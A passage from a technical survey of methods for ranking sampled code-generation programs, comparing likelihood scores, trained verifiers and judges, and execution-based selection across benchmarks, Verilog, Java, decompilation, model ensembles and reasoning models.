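A selector can also learn from examples which results are plausible. LEVER, a 2023 method by Ni, Iyer and colleagues, trains a separate model, called a verifier, on programs known to be right or wrong. The verifier takes the description, the program and its execution result, and estimates the probability that the program is correct. For example, if the task is to count the singers in a database, the verifier can give a low probability to a query that returns a list of names, even without having the correct count.

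LEVER multiplies this estimate by the language model's probability for the program. It then adds up the products for all programs with the same result:

score(result r) = Σ p(y | x) · v(x, y, r)

where the sum covers the sampled programs y that produce r, and v is the verifier's estimate.

Suppose program P has a probability of 0.01 and a verifier score of 0.7, while program Q has a probability of 0.03 and a verifier score of 0.6. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.007 for P and 0.018 for Q, so Q ranks higher despite its lower verifier score. If a third program with a probability of 0.02 and a verifier score of 0.7 produces the same result as P, that result's total is 0.007 + 0.014 = 0.021, and it ranks first.

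The probability term helps when the verifier can't distinguish between two results, but it also introduces biases. If the term is the probability of the whole program, the bare `return` from the three-candidate example has a 33-fold advantage over the correct program. If the verifier assigned the correct program 0.9, it would have to assign the bare `return` less than about 0.027 for the correct program to win. Dropping the probability term would remove this bias, but every vote would then depend on the verifier alone.

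The need for training limits such methods. Li and colleagues left LEVER out of their comparison because its verifiers are specific to a task and a model. They tested CodeScore instead, a general model trained to predict from a program's text whether it will pass tests. It hardly helped. With CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, it scored 30.2% on HumanEval+, the same as random selection, and with DeepSeekCoder-6.7B it did slightly worse than random. CodeScore doesn't use the program's output, so these results are weak evidence about verifiers that do.

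### Ranking programs that all pass the visible tests

A program can pass every visible test and still be wrong. In an extreme case, it just stores the expected answers and returns them for the matching inputs. Models are most likely to write such a program when the prompt contains the tests, because they can then copy the answers.

A candidate D of this kind can be added to the three-candidate example. The bare `return` and the repetitive program fail the visible tests, leaving only D and the correct program, B. The numbers are again invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence of how often each score works.

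| Candidate | Tokens | Forward sum | Forward mean | Reverse sum | Coder-Reviewer, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, correct program | 20 | −8.0 | −0.40 | −12 | −20.0 |
| D with one stored answer | 12 | −6.0 | −0.50 | −30 | −36.0 |
| D with three stored answers | 40 | −9.0 | −0.23 | −30 | −39.0 |

When D stores one answer, it is short and has a better sum than B. When it stores three, it is longer and repetitive, and has a better mean than B. B scores better on reverse likelihood in both cases, because there is little in a list of stored answers to indicate what the function is for.

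This advantage shrinks if the scored description includes the tests. Suppose one test adds −15 to B's reverse score, because the test's numbers are hard to predict, but only −1 to D's, because D contains them. B's lead over the version of D with one stored answer then falls from 18 to 4. Leaving the tests out of the description is safer when computing reverse likelihood.

Running the survivors on a new input is safer still, because D has no stored answer for it, while correct programs will tend to agree. The input must be new to the model, however. In their MBPP experiments, Shi and colleagues included the first test and its expected answer in the prompt, then used that test's input for the vote, so a program that had copied the answer would have matched the correct ones.

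Some wrong programs pass the visible tests by storing the answers, but more commonly they miss an edge case, such as an empty list. The experiments by Li and colleagues give some evidence of how well likelihood ranking works on such programs, because they evaluated the same selected programs with both the original tests and much larger suites. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy of the filter alone, followed by the accuracy when the surviving programs are ranked by the mean.

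| Model and benchmark | Original tests | Larger test suites |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 70.0 / 71.0 | 59.7 / 60.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP sanitized | 77.4 / 78.1 | 60.8 / 59.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B, HumanEval | 75.4 / 77.4 | 63.4 / 65.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B, MBPP sanitized | 81.9 / 82.8 | 64.7 / 64.1 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, HumanEval | 88.4 / 90.5 | 78.7 / 79.1 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, MBPP sanitized | 87.4 / 88.5 | 72.6 / 72.8 |

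The mean helps in all six settings when programs are scored on the original tests, with an average gain of 1.3 points. It helps in only four when they are scored on the larger suites, and the average gain falls to 0.3. The differences are small, but they suggest that selecting by the mean sometimes picks a familiar-looking solution that handles the usual cases and misses unusual ones. Code for unusual cases may also be harder to predict, which would lower the mean of a program that includes it.

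Adding reverse likelihood did slightly better. Across the seven settings in the earlier table, ranking the survivors by a version of Coder-Reviewer that divides both terms by program length gained an average of 1.0 points over the filter alone, while ranking them by the mean gained 0.7. Both gains were much smaller than the 8.5 to 12.7 points from output agreement.

Automated program repair has the same problem. A repair tool generates many patches for a bug, and a patch that passes the project's tests may only hide the bug or break something the tests don't cover. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* uses token entropy to rank the patches that pass, on the theory that a correct patch should make the code more predictable.

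The studies of human-written bugs by Ray and colleagues and by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, described earlier, support this theory on average. They also suggest that the signal is weak and can be reversed when the bug was in the model's training data. Ranking patches by entropy could therefore place an incorrect patch that resembles the training data above a less typical but correct one, even when both pass the tests.

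## What decides the size of the gain

With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, ranking by mean log-probability gained 12.5 points over random selection. With Llama-3-8B on BigCodeBench, ranking by the sum lost 5 points. Users can narrow the range of likely results before generating a pool of samples, because much of the difference depends on how varied the samples are, which single program the ranked pick would replace, and what kind of code the task needs.

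### Headroom

Reranking can improve on random selection only for tasks whose pools contain both correct and incorrect programs. Cao and colleagues report the headroom for each of their 12 settings, with pools of ten programs. The table shows how many points the sum gains over random selection, and what share of the headroom the sum and CodeRSA each recover.

| Benchmark | Model | Headroom | Gain of the sum | Share, sum | Share, CodeRSA |
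|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 32.9 | +5.9 | 18% | 41% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | +0.4 | 1% | 32% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 18.0 | +2.3 | 13% | 31% |
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-70B | 33.2 | +4.8 | 14% | 39% |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 43.7 | +7.7 | 18% | 27% |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.9 | +5.3 | 24% | 37% |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 21.0 | +3.3 | 16% | 44% |
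| MBPP+ | Llama-3-70B | 29.1 | +2.8 | 10% | 33% |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | −5.0 | −17% | 17% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1 | −0.6 | −2% | 10% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 8.9 | +3.2 | 36% | 40% |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-70B | 8.7 | +0.2 | 2% | 30% |

Ranking by the sum gains 2.5 points on average out of a headroom of 25.5, or about a tenth. CodeRSA recovers nearly a third of the headroom. As a rough forecast, ranking by the sum adds about 3 points where the headroom is 30 and about 1 point where it is 9.

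The forecast is rough because more room for improvement doesn't reliably bring a larger gain for the sum. Across the 12 settings, the correlation between headroom and gain is 0.27 for the sum and 0.74 for CodeRSA. With Llama-3-8B on BigCodeBench, the sum does worse than chance despite ample headroom.

The mean recovers a similar range of shares of the headroom in the experiments by Li and colleagues, who used pools of 50. Across their three models, it recovers between 18% and 28% on HumanEval+ and between 1% and 11% on sanitized MBPP with the larger test suites.

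A stronger model often leaves less headroom for reranking, sometimes because more of its candidates are correct on the tasks it can solve. On BigCodeBench, Llama-3-8B's pools contain a correct program for 44.6% of tasks and Llama-3-70B's for 45.6%, so the best accuracy that reranking could reach is almost the same for both. But in pools with at least one correct program, an average of 3.4 of the ten candidates are correct for the smaller model and 8.1 for the larger one. A random pick from those pools is therefore already right about four times in five for the larger model.

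Cao and colleagues also took 1,000 pools from across all their settings, measured how often pairs of candidates in each pool had different test outcomes, and divided the pools into quarters by this rate of disagreement. CodeRSA was the best method in the two quarters with the most disagreement. Coder-Reviewer and Consensus-WUCS were strongest in the quarter with the least disagreement, and Consensus-WUCS also led in the quarter with the second-least. The quarters mix models and benchmarks, so task difficulty could explain part of this pattern.

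### The greedy baseline

In practice, a program chosen by reranking usually replaces a greedy program rather than a random sample. The next table lists earlier results that include both baselines. The three CodeLlama rows come from Li and colleagues. The other three rows, all on HumanEval, come from *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation*.

| Model and benchmark | Score | Random | Greedy | Ranked pick | Gain over random | Gain over greedy |
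|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval+ | Mean | 30.2 | 39.0 | 38.7 | +8.5 | −0.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP sanitized | Mean | 41.9 | 44.8 | 42.6 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, LiveCodeBench | Mean | 13.3 | 13.4 | 16.3 | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| StarCoder | Coder-Reviewer | 32.6 | 39.6 | 38.7 | +6.1 | −0.9 |
| WizardCoder-15B | Coder-Reviewer | 45.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| CodeGen2.5-Instruct | Coder-Reviewer | 26.7 | 28.1 | 45.6 | +18.9 | +17.5 |

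In four of the six rows, reranking dozens of programs gives slightly worse results than generating one by greedy decoding. Reranking still gives a gain where greedy decoding is hardly better than a random sample, as on LiveCodeBench and with CodeGen2.5-Instruct. For Codex-S in 2021, reranking gained about 12 points over random selection, but probably only about 7 over greedy decoding.

The size of the gain depends largely on the sampling temperature. A higher temperature lowers the accuracy of random selection, so part of a large gain over that baseline can come from recovering accuracy lost to the higher temperature.

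The gain over greedy decoding equals the share of tasks that only reranking solves minus the share that only greedy decoding solves. Suppose greedy decoding solves 40 of 100 tasks. If reranking solves nine of the other 60 but fails eight of the 40, the result changes on 17 tasks for a net gain of one. Adding the greedy program to the pool limits these losses, because a sample then replaces the greedy program only if the sample scores higher. A wrong sample can still outscore a correct greedy program.

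### Verilog

The clearest loss to greedy decoding comes from Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several selectors on two benchmarks, VerilogEval-v2 (156 problems) and ResBench (56 problems). They sampled ten programs per problem at temperature 1.0 and used greedy decoding as the baseline.

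The paper had likelihood scores for only six of its nine models. It compares reranking by mean likelihood, which averages 35.5% on VerilogEval-v2 over those six models, with greedy decoding, which averages 54.0% over all nine. This exaggerates the loss from reranking, because the other three are strong commercial models. The table below averages every method over the same six models.

| Selection | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
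|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 41.8 | 45.5 |
| Mean | 35.5 | 39.9 |
| Coder-Reviewer, summed | 35.4 | 39.9 |
| CodeT with the model's own tests | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| CodeT with tests from GPT-5 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter judge | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| Oracle | 61.9 | 73.8 |

The mean still scores about 6 points below greedy decoding on each benchmark, and it does worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception is HaVen, a Verilog-specialized model, which gains 7.1 points (four problems) on ResBench.

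Other selectors found better programs in the same pools, so the pools did not cause the poor result. Selecting with tests written by GPT-5 beat greedy decoding by 7.6 and 11.0 points. However, the study has no random baseline. At a temperature of 1.0, a randomly chosen program may be much worse than the greedy one, so selecting by mean likelihood could have beaten random choice and still done worse than greedy decoding.

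Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to Verilog being unlike the languages that dominate training data, which would make the models' probabilities unreliable. If so, the three models with extra Verilog training should lose less than the three general code models. They do on ResBench, where they lose an average of 2.4 points against 8.9 for the general models, but on VerilogEval-v2 they lose more, 7.9 points against 4.7. The explanation is plausible, but these mixed results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

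### Java and a trained judge

In Java, ranking by likelihood gave a small but consistent gain. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) tested five generators with 1.3 to 4 billion parameters on 145 held-out tasks, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 and repeating each experiment ten times. The tasks came from Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP and from CoderEval, whose functions are taken from open-source projects and often depend on other code.

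The table shows the percentage of programs picked from ten candidates that were correct. The last column gives the accuracy of a single program from the largest model tested in the same family.

| Generator | Random | Mean | RankEF | Fine-tuned judge | Larger model, one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.4 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 42.9 |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 37.4 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 42.4 |
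| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| Phi-4 mini | 18.9 | 22.1 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 47.2 | 54.3 |

Ranking by the mean improves on random selection by 0.9 to 3.2 points (2.0 on average), and ranking by the judge improves on it by 4.8 to 21.7 points (12.6 on average). Selecting from ten samples by the mean never does as well as taking one program from the larger model, but selecting by the judge does better for four of the five generators. The lead for DeepSeek Coder is not statistically significant.

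The judge is a small model, Qwen2.5 Coder with 3 billion parameters. It takes the description and a candidate as input and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The selector picks the candidate that the judge rates most likely to be correct. RankEF is an earlier judge with 770 million parameters, whose training also includes the results of running the code.

Training made the judge agree more closely with test results. Crupi and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The Qwen model scored 0.35 before training and 0.57 after, slightly above the 0.54 of GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model without this training. The trained judge still made many mistakes. In a sample of 223 wrong programs it had accepted, 60% contained an algorithmic error it had overlooked.

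Like LEVER's verifier, the judge needs labelled examples. Crupi and colleagues used 19,484 programs for 504 tasks, all tested in advance. These came from the same benchmarks and five generators as the test programs, so the judge may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of task. The main advantage of likelihood in this comparison is that it needs no labels.

Gemma-3 gained the least from both likelihood and the judge. Crupi and colleagues observed that it tended to write the same program repeatedly, which leaves any selector fewer alternatives. They report no oracle score, so we can't tell how much a perfect selector would have improved each generator's results.

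The extra time comes mainly from generating and judging more programs. With Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, generating and judging ten candidates took 19.7 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The larger Qwen model took 6.7 seconds for one program, but on a card that cost about $17,500.

### Decompilation

Decompilation turns a compiled program back into source code. It suits likelihood ranking in one respect, because the compiled program specifies what the source code must do far more precisely than a sentence of English would. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) tested 17 selectors that don't run the code, not counting random selection. They used C functions from two benchmarks: HumanEval-Decompile, which has short, self-contained functions, and ExeBench, which has functions from real projects.

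One model received assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, and another received the rough C-like output of Ghidra, a conventional decompiler. The researchers drew 100 candidates per function at temperatures from 0 to 1. Most selectors, including the mean, ranked only the candidates that compiled.

| Benchmark | Input | Random | Mean | Oracle | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
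| HumanEval-Decompile | Ghidra output | 68.2 | 73.3 | 92.7 | 21% |
| HumanEval-Decompile | Assembly | 47.0 | 55.0 | 80.4 | 24% |
| ExeBench | Ghidra output | 69.5 | 70.4 | 86.8 | 5% |
| ExeBench | Assembly | 59.4 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 35% |

In three of the four settings, the mean was the best selector that didn't run the code. The exception was ExeBench with Ghidra output, where the mean gained 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs, and a consensus method gained 3.0.

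Mächtle and colleagues suggest that ExeBench's project-specific code is too unfamiliar to the model for its probabilities to be informative. Two of their results fit poorly with this explanation. The other model gained 5.7 points on the same benchmark. And when they fed each model the true source code token by token, the Ghidra model's top prediction was right for 87.3% of tokens on ExeBench and only 80.9% on HumanEval-Decompile, where reranking by the mean worked much better. Reranking evidently requires the model to predict correct candidates better than incorrect ones, not just to predict correct code well.

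The accuracies leave out functions for which no candidate compiled. For ExeBench with assembly input, only 428 of 1,000 functions remained. Counting the others as failures reduces the gain from 5.7 points to about 2.4.

Mixing temperatures may also exaggerate the gain from ranking by the mean. Candidates sampled at a low temperature tend to have higher probabilities, so this ranking partly selects for low temperature. Without a greedy baseline for these pools, it is unclear how much of the gain a single greedy program would have achieved.

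On ExeBench, a selector that used execution results came within 0.5 points of the oracle for both inputs. But it relied on precise input-output pairs, which someone analysing an unknown program rarely has.

The oracle score rose steeply over the first 20 candidates and levelled off between 60 and 80. Each candidate took about 0.13 seconds to generate, so a pool of 100 took 12.6 seconds. The later candidates took just as long to generate as the early ones but added little to the possible gain from reranking.

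### Pools from several models

Sampling programs from several models increases the possible gain from reranking, since different models solve different tasks, but it also makes probabilities harder to compare. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, combined ten open-weight models from five families. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, which gave pools of 50 programs for five models and 100 for all ten.

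Every model in the group scored every candidate by the program's log-probability divided by its length in bytes instead of tokens, to reduce the effect of different vocabularies. The selector added up the scores and kept ten candidates, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the tests. The baseline took the first one or two programs from each model.

The table shows the number of problems solved with all ten models. HumanEval-Java and Defects4J require repairs to faulty Java functions.

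| Benchmark | Problems | Baseline | Ten most probable | Ten least probable | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java | 164 | 123 | 114 | 79 | 141 |
| Defects4J | 525 | 97 | 116 | 87 | 205 |
| LiveCodeBench | 454 | 169 | 116 | 89 | 185 |

Including the two groups of five models, the most probable candidates did worse than the baseline in every case except Defects4J with all ten models, which makes eight of nine. But the most probable candidates beat the least probable ones in all nine cases, so the probabilities were informative about correctness.

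When a user can keep ten programs, ten versions of the same idea waste most of the places, and the most probable candidates are likely to resemble each other. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that choosing candidates with widely spread scores usually worked much better. On Defects4J with all ten models, choosing candidates spread across the same probability score solved 152 problems instead of 116. This result is only weak evidence about how to choose a single program.

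The baseline also used likelihood, but only to rank each model's own programs, not to compare programs across models. It took the first program from each model's beam search, which keeps the most probable partial programs at each step and normally lists the best-scoring result first. On LiveCodeBench, this baseline solved 53 more problems than the pooled ranking.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

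Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. Either could change how well the probability the model assigns to a program predicts whether the program is correct.

A simplified case shows the possible effect of reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximizes a reward r(x, y), minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the old model. The ideal result is

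log p_new(y | x) = log p_old(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every candidate. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 otherwise, training adds 1/β to the sum log-probability of every correct program. With β = 0.2 this is 5, so a wrong program that led a correct one by 2 now trails it by 3.

The same training reduces the need for a ranking. If the old model wrote a correct program 30% of the time, adding 5 to each correct program's log-probability raises that to 98%. Random selection is then nearly perfect, so reranking can add very little. Real training achieves less than this, particularly on tasks unlike those it used. And if the reward measures how much people like an answer, the score shifts towards the style they prefer, whether or not the program works.

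The available results show that likelihood is still linked to correctness to some degree after instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, and the sum beat random selection in 10 of 12 settings. In the Java study, the mean beat random selection for all five generators. But neither study ranked the same pools with a model before and after tuning, so they don't show whether tuning weakened the link. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of tuning, because they also differ in size and training data.

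In a fine-tuning experiment, Mächtle and colleagues tested the Ghidra-based model on 1,000 deliberately obfuscated samples, then trained it for one pass over similar data and tested it again. Ranking by the mean rose from 58.1% to 77.1%, and selection by execution from 79.5% to 88.8%, so the gap narrowed from 21.4 percentage points to 11.7. This is consistent with the probabilities becoming more informative, but the new pools may simply have contained more correct programs. The experiment also covered training on only one task, not general instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

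Instruction-tuned chat models often write an explanation before the code. The token probabilities recorded for the code then depend on that explanation, so two identical programs can get different scores. Rescoring every extracted program after the same prompt removes this difference.

### Models that reason first

The problem is more serious for models that write a long reasoning trace before the program. The probability of program y given the task is an average over all the traces z that the model might have written:

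p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The log-probabilities recorded during generation give only p(y | x, z) for the one trace z that preceded the program. They measure how predictable the program was given the plan in that trace, not how likely the model was to generate that plan.

Suppose a model chooses a correct plan 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. After the correct plan, it writes program A with probability 0.5, because there are several natural ways to code it. After the wrong plan, it writes program B with probability 0.9. If each program can only follow from its own plan, A's overall probability is 0.35 and B's is 0.27. But the recorded log-probabilities are for each program given its plan, −0.69 for A and −0.11 for B, so the ranking picks B, the wrong program.

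If the trace already contains a draft of the code, the final program is mostly a copy of it. The model then assigns almost every token a probability close to 1, whether the draft was right or wrong, and the remaining differences in likelihood between candidates may be unrelated to correctness.

Including the trace in the score doesn't solve this. A trace of 5,000 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.3 contributes −1,500 to the sum, while a program may contribute −20. Ranking by the sum would mostly order samples by trace length, much as it sometimes favoured short responses in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

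A better estimate of p(y | x) requires several traces:

1. Sample K new traces for the task, separate from those that produced the candidates.
2. Compute the probability of every candidate after each trace.
3. Average the K probabilities for each candidate, and rank by the average.

The traces must be new because a candidate gets an unfairly high likelihood after the trace that led to it. Scoring ten candidates after each of ten traces takes 100 scores over long texts. A candidate's average can also depend on one or two traces that happen to match its plan, so the ranking is noisy when K, the number of traces, is small. Scoring all the programs without a trace takes less computation and treats them equally, but it measures what the model would write without reasoning.

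Cao et al., Crupi et al., and Mächtle et al. all used models that normally write the program without a separate reasoning stage, so their gains don't show how much likelihood ranking would help with a reasoning model.

### Access to log-probabilities

A user can apply these scores only if the software returns the necessary probabilities. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 through the providers' interfaces and had no probabilities for them, so they left all three out of their likelihood results. But DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 have public weights, so someone with enough hardware could run them and compute the scores directly.

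Different scores need different levels of access:

| What the software returns | What the user can compute |
|---|---|
| Text only | Token overlap between candidates (UCS), or a separate judge's score |
| Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Also the sum, the mean and Consensus-WUCS |
| Log-probabilities of text the user supplies | Also reverse likelihood, Coder-Reviewer, CodeRSA and new scores for cleaned programs |

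Reverse likelihood requires scoring supplied text, which an interface may be unable to do even if it returns log-probabilities for its own output. Asking the model to write a new description doesn't help, because the probabilities would be for the new wording. Access can differ between models from one provider, so the documentation for the exact model and mode matters more than the provider's general policy. For a reasoning model, averaging over traces is also impossible if the provider hides them.

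If the generator returns only text, an open-weight model can score the programs instead. In cross-model tests by Cao and colleagues, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points, which suggests that this can work for CodeRSA. But those tests swapped two small models of similar size. A small model may assign a low probability to a much stronger model's correct but unusual program, and rank it below a more typical one that fails.
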